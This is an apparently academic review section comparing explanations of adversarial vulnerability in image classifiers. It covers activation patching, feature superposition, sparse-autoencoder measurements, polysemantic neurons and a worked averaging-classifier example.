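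A more recent experiment on CLIP agrees with the CIFAR-10 result. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaces the modules of a standard CLIP model one by one with those of a robust version and measures accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. Replacing the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, and the first attention module produced most of the gain in robustness. The early replacements also caused most of the loss in clean accuracy. Because the replacements accumulate, however, the later modules were tested only after the early ones had been replaced.

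Siddiqui and Breuel also compared activations from clean and attacked images by projecting them onto two dimensions. In an ordinary network, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they overlapped almost completely. Siddiqui and Breuel inferred that attacks on ordinary networks produce activations that natural images never produce, rather than imitating another class. Ilyas and colleagues' theory that attacks add patterns of the target class can still be true, because PGD doesn't stop at the first error and can push a predictive pattern far beyond its strength in natural images.

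### Replacing single channels

Replacing activations tests causation more precisely, because the network's weights stay the same. The experimenter runs two images through a network, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies this method to vision transformers that count objects. Copying the activations of an extra object into the run on a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. As the title indicates, a network does not always use the information that a researcher can read from its activations.

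Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, used this test on the first convolutional layer, which outputs one channel per filter. They kept the activations of a clean image, replaced a few channels with their values from the attacked image, and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. They used only images that the network had classified correctly.

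In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, replacing one of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Replacing the worst set of three lowered it by about 98 points, while most other sets of three had little effect. Three single-channel losses would add up to at most 57 points, so the effects of replacing channels reinforce one another. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, replacing the worst sets of four among 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A network that separates 3s from 7s failed seriously only when almost half of its 16 channels were replaced.

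These results came from a version of PGD at 8/255, or 0.3 for the digits. With two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, Coppola and Lee had to replace nearly all the channels to cause a similar loss, although the ranking of the channels by their effect on the logits was much the same. They took this to mean that attacks affect the activations in very different ways. A simpler explanation is that the other two attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works. Their images end up barely across the decision boundary, while PGD images end up much further across it, so restoring even a few clean channels is enough to correct the prediction for the other two attacks.

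Mixing clean and attacked channels may also create a state that no real image can produce, and the later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns more generally that an effect measured by replacing activations at one site cannot simply be reused to explain the rest of the circuit, the set of connected components that carries out a task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces whole circuits in vision transformers and uses the results to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which misleading words appear in the picture. No one seems to have traced a comparable circuit for small pixel perturbations yet.

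### Why these layers are sensitive

Coppola and Lee found that the most harmful channels tended to have filters with larger weights, which magnify any perturbation. But larger weights magnify the differences between ordinary images equally, so they alone do not make a perturbation larger relative to those differences. Coppola and Lee also suggested that these filters might be sensitive because they detect useful but non-robust features. To test this, one could repeat the channel replacement with attacks like Nakkiran's, which contain no useful features. If the same channels caused the errors, their sensitivity could not depend on such features alone.

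Siddiqui and Breuel found that resetting a single early layer of a trained network to untrained weights tended to raise robust accuracy, even though clean accuracy usually fell sharply. Training therefore seems to create part of the sensitivity. Another possible cause is that features within a layer have overlapping directions, so a perturbation aimed at one also affects others. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that PGD images activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers of a ResNet-18.

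## Superposition of features inside the network

In this section, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. Ilyas and colleagues used the word more broadly, for any function that turns an image into a number. A layer with n activations can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

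Suppose each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and an activation a_i, and the layer's activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto v_j:

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with v_j. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to one another.

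Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. With features that were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced 72 degrees apart in a pentagon.

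In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. If only feature 0 is active, with a value of 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes all the false readings. But if features 1 and 4 are both active with a value of 1 and feature 0 is not active, feature 0 has a readout of 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction. Sparse data rarely contains such combinations, but an attacker can create them.

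Gorton and Lewis describe the same weakness on a larger scale in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attack changes each by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the target's readout changes by 1. The small changes add up across features as they do across pixels in the linear argument.

### Five class directions in a plane

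A small classifier shows which inputs an attack changes. Each of its five inputs gives the evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the inputs x_i into two numbers, h = Σ x_i v_i, where the v_i are the pentagon's directions. It then computes the logit of class c as v_c·h.

An attacker who wants the network to output class 1 instead of class 0 has to raise (v₁ − v₀)·h. Changing input i by δ_i raises this product by δ_i times v_i·(v₁ − v₀), so the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 length makes each δ_i proportional to v_i·(v₁ − v₀). The table compares this with a network that has five hidden units and orthogonal directions. The tie is where the logits of classes 0 and 1 are equal.

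| Input | Original evidence | Attack weight, pentagon | Evidence at the tie, pentagon | Attack weight, orthogonal | Evidence at the tie, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.90 | −1 | 0.65 |
| Class 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Class 2 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Class 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Class 4 | 0.30 | −1.12 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the pentagon, the inputs for classes 2 and 4 change the most, even though the perturbation is meant to switch the output from class 0 to class 1. The direction v₁ − v₀ is at 126 degrees, 18 degrees from class 2 and almost opposite class 4, so changing those two inputs is the most efficient way to move h in that direction. At the tie, class 0 still has more than twice as much evidence as class 1. A slightly longer perturbation makes the network output "class 1", although the correct label is still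 clearly 0.

With orthogonal directions, the logits equal the evidence. When the logits tie, the evidence is therefore tied too, and perturbing the input further produces a real member of class 1. The attacker also needs a longer perturbation, 0.49 compared with 0.26 when the directions are not orthogonal.

The pentagon reduces the length of the perturbation needed for an attack in two ways. Interference reduces the original margin from 0.70 to 0.48, and the network magnifies the perturbation, changing the logits by 2.5 times the perturbation's length. This factor is the number of features per dimension, 5/2. In general, if m unit-length directions share n dimensions, and the network reads each feature along its own direction, some perturbation always changes the readouts by at least m/n times its length.

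### Varying superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition increased, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them:

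h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was active, from every input down to 10% of inputs. Each feature that the network represents has a weight vector of length about 1, so they measured features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared weights in W by 20, the number of dimensions. The attack added a little noise to the input and then took one gradient step to make the reconstruction worse. The perturbation's ℓ2 length was 10% of the average input's.

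Vulnerability rose with both sparsity and superposition. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped once, where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the ReLU may be responsible, because raising one feature of a pair pushes its partner's readout below zero, and the ReLU removes the error.

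The way superposition is measured makes the high correlation less surprising. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network multiplies its input by WᵀW. The output of this multiplication depends on at most 20 directions of the input, and the matrix's average magnification along them is exactly the sum of squared weights divided by 20. The measure of superposition therefore also measures how strongly the network magnifies perturbations. The experiment confirms that packing features together makes this kind of network sensitive, but it does not compare superposition with other sources of sensitivity.

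Sparser data also changes the inputs on which the attack is tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make sparse models look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks at the same sparsity. They trained networks with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs, which made them less vulnerable and left them with fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

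Many of the robust networks were more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others. If so, the number of features per dimension cannot predict robustness exactly.

### What adversarial training discards

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network to study why adversarial training lowers superposition. At four levels of sparsity, chosen from the range where the effect was consistent, adversarially trained networks represented fewer features than ordinary ones in the same 20 dimensions, and so had less superposition.

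To see which features the networks dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels, where features were active about a tenth of the time.

This result fits the theory of non-robust features, but the set-up made it likely. The strong features account for most of the input's length, so an attack with 10% of that length has a size of about 1, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. Ignoring a faint feature adds a squared error of at most 0.04, and representing it gives the attacker another way to cause errors. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of predicting labels, so the faint features are not useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.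 The experiment shows how adversarial training could reduce superposition by making a network drop fragile features, but Elimadi leaves the question of whether this happens in an image classifier to future work.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied larger versions of the five-direction classifier, with trained weights. Each class has one or more inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses the input x into a hidden vector h = W_e x, which has fewer units than there are classes, and computes the logit of class c as w_c·h. Because the correct label depends only on these sums, the researchers could recalculate it after every attack and count an error only if the attack had left the correct label unchanged.

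They proved that the perturbation of a given ℓ2 length that most increases class k's logit relative to class j's is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

A perturbation δ changes the hidden units by W_e δ, and so changes the difference between the two logits by (w_k − w_j)·W_e δ. This equals the dot product of δ with W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), which is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The attack weights for the pentagon come from this formula.

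PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means an identical direction) was 0.97 for the network with six classes and two hidden units, 0.96 for 30 classes and ten units, and 0.92 for 90 classes and 30 units. Random directions scored 0.00. Adding a ReLU to the output made no difference in the two larger networks. For 90 classes, two attacks that do not use the network's gradients scored 0.79 and 0.55.

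This agreement is weak evidence for superposition by itself. The network is linear, so the formula gives the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and PGD follows gradients. The formula and PGD would also agree in a linear network without superposition. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount of overlap.

When the network had as many hidden units as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and 1,000 attempts to produce an adversarial example all failed. The next table shows how robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 changed as the number of classes grew.

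| Hidden units | One class per unit | Two classes per unit | Three classes per unit | Four classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, since robust accuracy is lower with five classes than with two even without compression. But this effect is small. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five hidden units and only 31.0% with six classes in two hidden units, so compression must cause most of the fall.

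Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts. In these synthetic tasks, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, which disappear when superposition is removed.

### When attacks transfer

The formula depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbation is best against both. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this could explain transfer by training networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. The similarity figures compare the angles between class directions in pairs of networks with six classes and two hidden units.

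| How the inputs occur together | Similarity of the angles | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In pairs from two classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| In a fixed circular order of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

In the last case, classes next to each other in the order were often active together. Networks tend to arrange such features to interfere as little as possible, which leaves few possible arrangements. Independent inputs allow many arrangements, so different networks can end up with different ones.

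In this account, adversarial examples can transfer between networks if the data lead those networks to overlap features in similar ways, even without a shared pattern that predicts the label.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow bottleneck layer just before the logits of a 12-layer vision transformer. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 units. For each successful attack, they used the gradients at the original image to estimate how much the perturbation changes each class's logit. They then compared these estimates with how much each class's direction overlaps with the direction from the original class to the target. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack must raise the target's logit relative to the original's.

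The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for PGD at ℓ∞ 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions.

| Bottleneck units | Overlap | Correlation between the lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

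The overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack well when the bottleneck was narrow. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The trend was similar in a ResNet-50, where the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so lower accuracy cannot explain the drop.

However, part of the correlation follows from how the final layer works. If an attack changes the bottleneck's activations by Δh, it changes class c's logit by w_c·Δh. The second list contains w_c·(w_t − w_s), where s is the original class and t the target. The lists agree whenever Δh points roughly along w_t − w_s, and a successful attack tends to change the activations in that direction, especially if there are only two dimensions. The correlation therefore shows which other logits an attack disturbs, but it doesn't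 explain why a tiny change in the pixels moves the bottleneck's activations so far.

Widening the bottleneck from two units to ten removed most of the overlap between class directions but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy fell from about 20% to 15%. In the toy networks, by contrast, reducing overlap had nearly eliminated adversarial examples.

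Stevinson and colleagues read these figures differently. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, along with clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed low. They take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. That seems right, but the same figures also show that overlap between class directions in the last layer is not the main cause. The experiment did not control features in earlier layers, which may still be in superposition.

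### Superposition without a bottleneck

A network can compress its activations even when it has plenty of units. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a bottleneck, using different amounts of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. They counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 384 activations before the logits. The count fell from 29 with the least weight decay to six with the most. The correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

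Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create adversarial vulnerability. But the correlation concerns which logits an attack affects, not how small a successful attack can be. Supporting the suggestion would also require showing that robust accuracy falls as weight decay increases, after allowing for any change in clean accuracy.

The overlaps between classes were similar in networks trained from different random starting points, and they often matched visual similarity, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to most other classes. This consistency between networks disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a transformer on CIFAR-10 that had already been trained on millions of ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If shared overlaps in the last layer cause transfer,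 attacks should transfer less well between the fine-tuned networks than between networks trained only on CIFAR-10. However, the fine-tuned networks share their original training, so attacks could still transfer through the earlier layers.

### Indirect measurements with sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a full list of the features in an ordinary network, so researchers cannot count them directly. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature.

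Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on an ordinary ResNet-18 and on three adversarially trained ones, all ImageNet classifiers. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. At each setting, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this to mean that the robust networks had less superposition, since features that are fewer and overlap less should be easier to separate, and they could think of no other explanation.

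Adversarial training may make the activations simpler. If a network no longer responds to faint detail, its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct, whether or not the lost detail was in superposition. The experiment also varies robustness and measures the effect on superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no one can directly vary superposition throughout a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

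These autoencoders also produced the earlier finding that PGD images activate 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last group of layers. The fast gradient sign method raised the average number of active features only from 126 to 128. A large increase at this depth is therefore characteristic of PGD, not of gradient attacks in general. PGD keeps altering the image after the first misclassification, which could account for some of the difference.

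In a preliminary test on CLIP, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the model still classified 99% of clean images correctly but no more than 2% of attacked ones, so the harmful change survives when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from its dictionary of features. The test doesn't show whether the attack activated those features through interference or by adding real evidence for them to the image.

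Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion about adversarial training. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activation is spread over the dictionary. If feature i accounts for a share p_i of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

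By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making networks more robust. The number of effective features tended to grow when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and to shrink when the task was complex or the network was small. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number grew in the deeper layers. Bereska and colleagues concluded that these results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

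These results contradict the claim that robust networks always have fewer features, but they are weaker evidence against the interference mechanism. F depends only on how active the features are, not on the angles between them, so two layers with the same F can have very different amounts of interference. In the toy experiments, robustness depended on the arrangement of features as well as their number.

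### Do real neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Superposition became popular partly because it seemed to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including its author, Cammarata, had misread the original evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural components but the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

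The other recent findings concern language models. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that some neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are polysemantic, although most have one dominant function.

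These results make it less likely that image classifiers generally pack unrelated concepts into single neurons, and the InceptionV1 result is the most relevant because it concerns an image classifier. But the results don't rule out interference elsewhere in a network. Transformers pass information between layers through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream, but not the neurons, to have compression similar to superposition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue that even if researchers found a perfect list of features, a network would still write and read them through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

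Some overlap is unavoidable in image classifiers too. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from 512 activations, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. The overlap need not be arbitrary, since classes that look alike may share directions. The attack formula works the same way whether or not the overlap is arbitrary, because it depends only on the angles between directions.

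Studies of neurons on ordinary inputs can also miss what matters to an attacker. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's expert layers to zero, and its loss on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many active neurons per word fragment as the smallest to stay within the same loss. Weak activations that hardly matter on average could still change a model's answer if an attack pushed thousands of them in a harmful direction at once.

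Researchers could test this on images by attacking both the original InceptionV1 and Cammarata's retrained, interpretable version, which has the same size and training data, and comparing the smallest perturbations that fool each. The architectural changes might affect robustness in other ways, but if the interpretable network is just as easy to fool, neurons that mix unrelated concepts are not the main reason InceptionV1 is vulnerable.

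## The explanations compared on one classifier and on the same facts

The explanations are easiest to compare when they all describe the same classifier. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classification problem well suited to this, because a short calculation gives every quantity the explanations use.

### A classifier that averages weak evidence

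In this version of the problem, each input is a list of 10,001 numbers with a label y of 1 or −1. The first number, the strong coordinate, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 10,000 numbers, the weak coordinates, each equal 0.03 times y plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The sign of a single weak coordinate matches y only 51.2% of the time.

A classifier can do much better by averaging the weak coordinates and taking the sign of the average. Averaging reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and leaves the 0.03 unchanged. The average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the classifier is correct for 99.87% of inputs.

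An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 away from the label. Each then has a mean of −0.03y, as if the input belonged to the other class, and accuracy drops to 0.13%.

| Explanation | Quantity | Value for the averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Change in the score when every weak coordinate shifts by 0.06 | 0.06 if the shifts match the weights, about 0.0006 if their signs are random |
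| Boundary tilt | Angle to the nearest-centroid classifier | About 17° |
| Geometry | Typical ℓ2 distance to an error | 3, the most possible on the weak coordinates at this error rate |
| Sensitivity | Lipschitz constant of the score | 0.01 in ℓ2, 1 in ℓ∞ |
| Certified bounds | Typical certified radius | 3 in ℓ2, 0.03 in ℓ∞ |
| Non-robust features | Usefulness of one weak coordinate | 0.03 before the attack, −0.03 after it |
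| Adversarial bugs | Clean accuracy after training on relabelled attacks | 99.4%, so the attack is not a bug |
| Activations | Change under attack, divided by the usual difference between two inputs | 0.04 at the input, 1.7 at the score |
| Superposition | Overlap between features in a hidden layer | None, as there is no hidden layer |

Dividing the typical score of 0.03 by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 3, which equals the true distance to the boundary because the score is linear. Randomised smoothing gives the same radius at every noise level. The geometric limit is also 3, because a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from normally distributed points for a given error rate, just as the edge of a cap does on a sphere.

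The relabelling figure comes from a version of the fixed-target experiment in which we attack every input and give it the opposite label. The weak coordinates then look like those of clean examples with the new label, while the strong coordinate disagrees with the new label 95% of the time. The best classifier for this altered data therefore gives the strong coordinate a negative weight, yet it still classifies 99.4% of clean inputs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same effect on photographs, but it was much weaker.

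The 17° tilt is real but explains almost none of the vulnerability here. The nearest-centroid classifier, which gives the strong coordinate a weight of 0.9 and each weak one 0.03, is 99.94% accurate on clean inputs and 0.3% accurate under the attack. The most accurate classifier possible gets 99.95% and 0.5%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that at this attack budget, no classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs can have a robust accuracy above 19δ, so any classifier more than 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. This limit comes from the data distribution, so collecting more data cannot raise it.

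### The ranking depends on the norm

A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is 95% accurate, both without an attack and under any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 1. By that measure it is far more robust than the averaging classifier. In the ℓ2 norm, the averaging classifier is more robust. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.5 can apply all of it to the strong coordinate and reduce the first classifier's accuracy to zero. The averaging classifier remains 93% accurate, because a perturbation of that size spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates moves each by only 0.015.

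Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the attacker's budget as well as on the data. The average of the weak coordinates is non-robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 and robust at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, while the strong coordinate is robust at the ℓ∞ budget and non-robust at the ℓ2 budget. In the ℓ2 norm, fragile linear features lie along directions in which the data varies little. In the ℓ∞ norm, a feature can also be fragile because it combines many coordinates.

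The effect of input dimension depends on what the extra coordinates contain. With a million weak coordinates and the mean still at 0.03, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary would stay at 0.03 and the ℓ2 distance would grow from 3 to 30. If the mean fell to 0.003, which keeps the accuracy at 99.87%, the ℓ2 distance would stay at 3 and the ℓ∞ distance would shrink to 0.003. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits resemble the first case, while the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues holds only if each coordinate carries less evidence as the input grows.

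### The same symptoms from useless coordinates

A small change to the problem produces almost the same measurements from a different cause. The strong coordinate stays, but noise unrelated to the label replaces the weak ones. The classifier adds up the strong coordinate and all the noise coordinates, with each noise coordinate multiplied by 0.003 or −0.003. The signs are random, as an accident of training might leave them. This classifier is 95.0% accurate, but shifting each noise coordinate by 0.06 in the harmful direction reduces its accuracy to 0.4%. Its angle to the nearest-centroid classifier is again 17°, and the ℓ∞ shift that typically reaches the boundary is again about 0.03.

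Retraining distinguishes the two cases. If we relabel the attacked inputs with the opposite class, the best classifier for them gets only 41% of clean inputs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack on the noise coordinates is therefore an adversarial bug. Removing the tilt also affects the two classifiers differently. Here, setting the 10,000 small weights to zero removes it and raises robust accuracy to 95% without lowering clean accuracy, whereas removing the tilt from the averaging classifier leaves robust accuracy at 0.3%. Steepness, tilt and ℓ∞ distance describe how each classifier fails, but not whether the failure comes from the data or the training.

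The dimension of the class regions does not show which classifier is robust either. The averaging classifier and the one that uses only the strong coordinate each give half the space to each class, and half the space has all 10,001 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a network cannot be robust unless its class regions have as few dimensions as the corresponding human concepts. The example shows that robustness does not require low-dimensional class regions in general, but it does not refute their claim, which concerns photographs, because photographs vary in far fewer directions than these inputs.

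### Predictions and observations

The next table shows what each explanation implies about five things researchers have measured. Some entries are implications that the explanation's proponents did not state. The table omits certified bounds and activation measurements because they measure vulnerability without explaining its cause.

| Explanation | More input dimensions | Larger model | Transfer | Training on relabelled attacks | Adversarial training |
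|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | More vulnerable, if the clean score grows more slowly than the attack's effect | No prediction | Yes, between models with similar weights | No prediction | Helps if the network becomes less steep near the images |
| Tilt from overfitting | No effect in itself | More tilt without regularisation | Unexplained | Fails | Reduces the tilt |
| High-dimensional geometry | Errors lie closer, relative to the length of the input | Helps only by reducing errors | No prediction | No prediction | Cannot pass the limit set by the error rate |
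| Law of robustness | More parameters needed | Helps | No prediction | No prediction | Needs a large network |
| Non-robust features | Depends on the patterns in the extra pixels | No prediction | Yes, between models trained on similar data | Works | Helps but costs accuracy |
| Adversarial bugs | No prediction | No prediction | No | Fails | Can help without costing accuracy |
| Superposition | No prediction | Helps if there are fewer features per dimension | Yes, if the data leads to similar overlaps | Works partly at best | Reduces overlap |
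| **Observed** | Detailed photographs need less change per pixel; for enlarged digits it depends on the training | Wider networks have more distant boundaries, but large undefended ones still fail | Common for PGD, rare for the smallest successful attacks | Works for PGD, fails for attacks built not to transfer | The best defence, usually at some cost in accuracy |

Almost all of the explanations allow for the success of adversarial training, so that success does little to distinguish them. The geometric limit is an exception. Madry and colleagues' robust MNIST network made more errors than an ordinary one, but those errors were further from the digits, so the error rate cannot explain why the ordinary network's boundary was close to them. Ilyas and colleagues similarly objected to geometric accounts in general, arguing that high dimension may prevent robustness on some datasets, but that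 researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on the standard ones.

The loss of clean accuracy gives some support to the non-robust features explanation. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training on the averaging problem produces a linear classifier that relies on the strong coordinate and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Their proof requires the weak coordinates to have a mean of at least 0.04 instead of 0.03. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports the same tradeoff between accuracy and robustness among 18 ImageNet networks. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example falls from 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. The networks also differ in architecture, so the curve does not show that higher accuracy causes the vulnerability. The high clean accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network suggests that part of the accuracy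 loss is avoidable.

Training a new network on relabelled adversarial examples is the best way to distinguish between the explanations, and the result depends on the attack. Any explanation that covers all adversarial examples has to allow for a new network learning something about clean images from some perturbations and nothing from others.

### Which explanations conflict

The linearity and non-robust features explanations are compatible. The averaging classifier is a linear function, and the numbers it adds up are non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues objected that linearity is not sufficient, because some adversarial examples violate a network's local linearity and less linear classifiers are no more robust. That objection limits how much linearity explains, but the two explanations remain compatible.

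Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting as a replacement for the linearity explanation. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) suggest combining the two, since many small changes could add up to carry an image across a tilted boundary. They think Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity is not the only cause but did not refute the linearity explanation.

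The explanation based on a lack of training data is also compatible with the one based on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows as √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 100 examples. Ilyas and colleagues see this as a natural consequence of their own theory. A robust classifier has to ignore non-robust features, so it learns less from each example.

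Tilting from overfitting conflicts with non-robust features when both are meant to explain the same attack. They disagree about whether the fragile directions improve accuracy on new images, as they do in the averaging problem but not in the version with useless coordinates. In an experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, which Serban and colleagues describe, removing the inputs that varied least barely improved robustness, but removing those that carried little information about the label had a significant effect. This counts against low variance as the main problem, but it does not decide between features and bugs, because an input with little information may be weakly useful or completely useless.

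The "feature" and "bug" explanations compete when applied to a single perturbation, though Crawford and colleagues think many attacks fall somewhere between them. Both explanations can apply to the same network, since PGD finds both kinds of perturbation. Adversarial training gives some protection against both.

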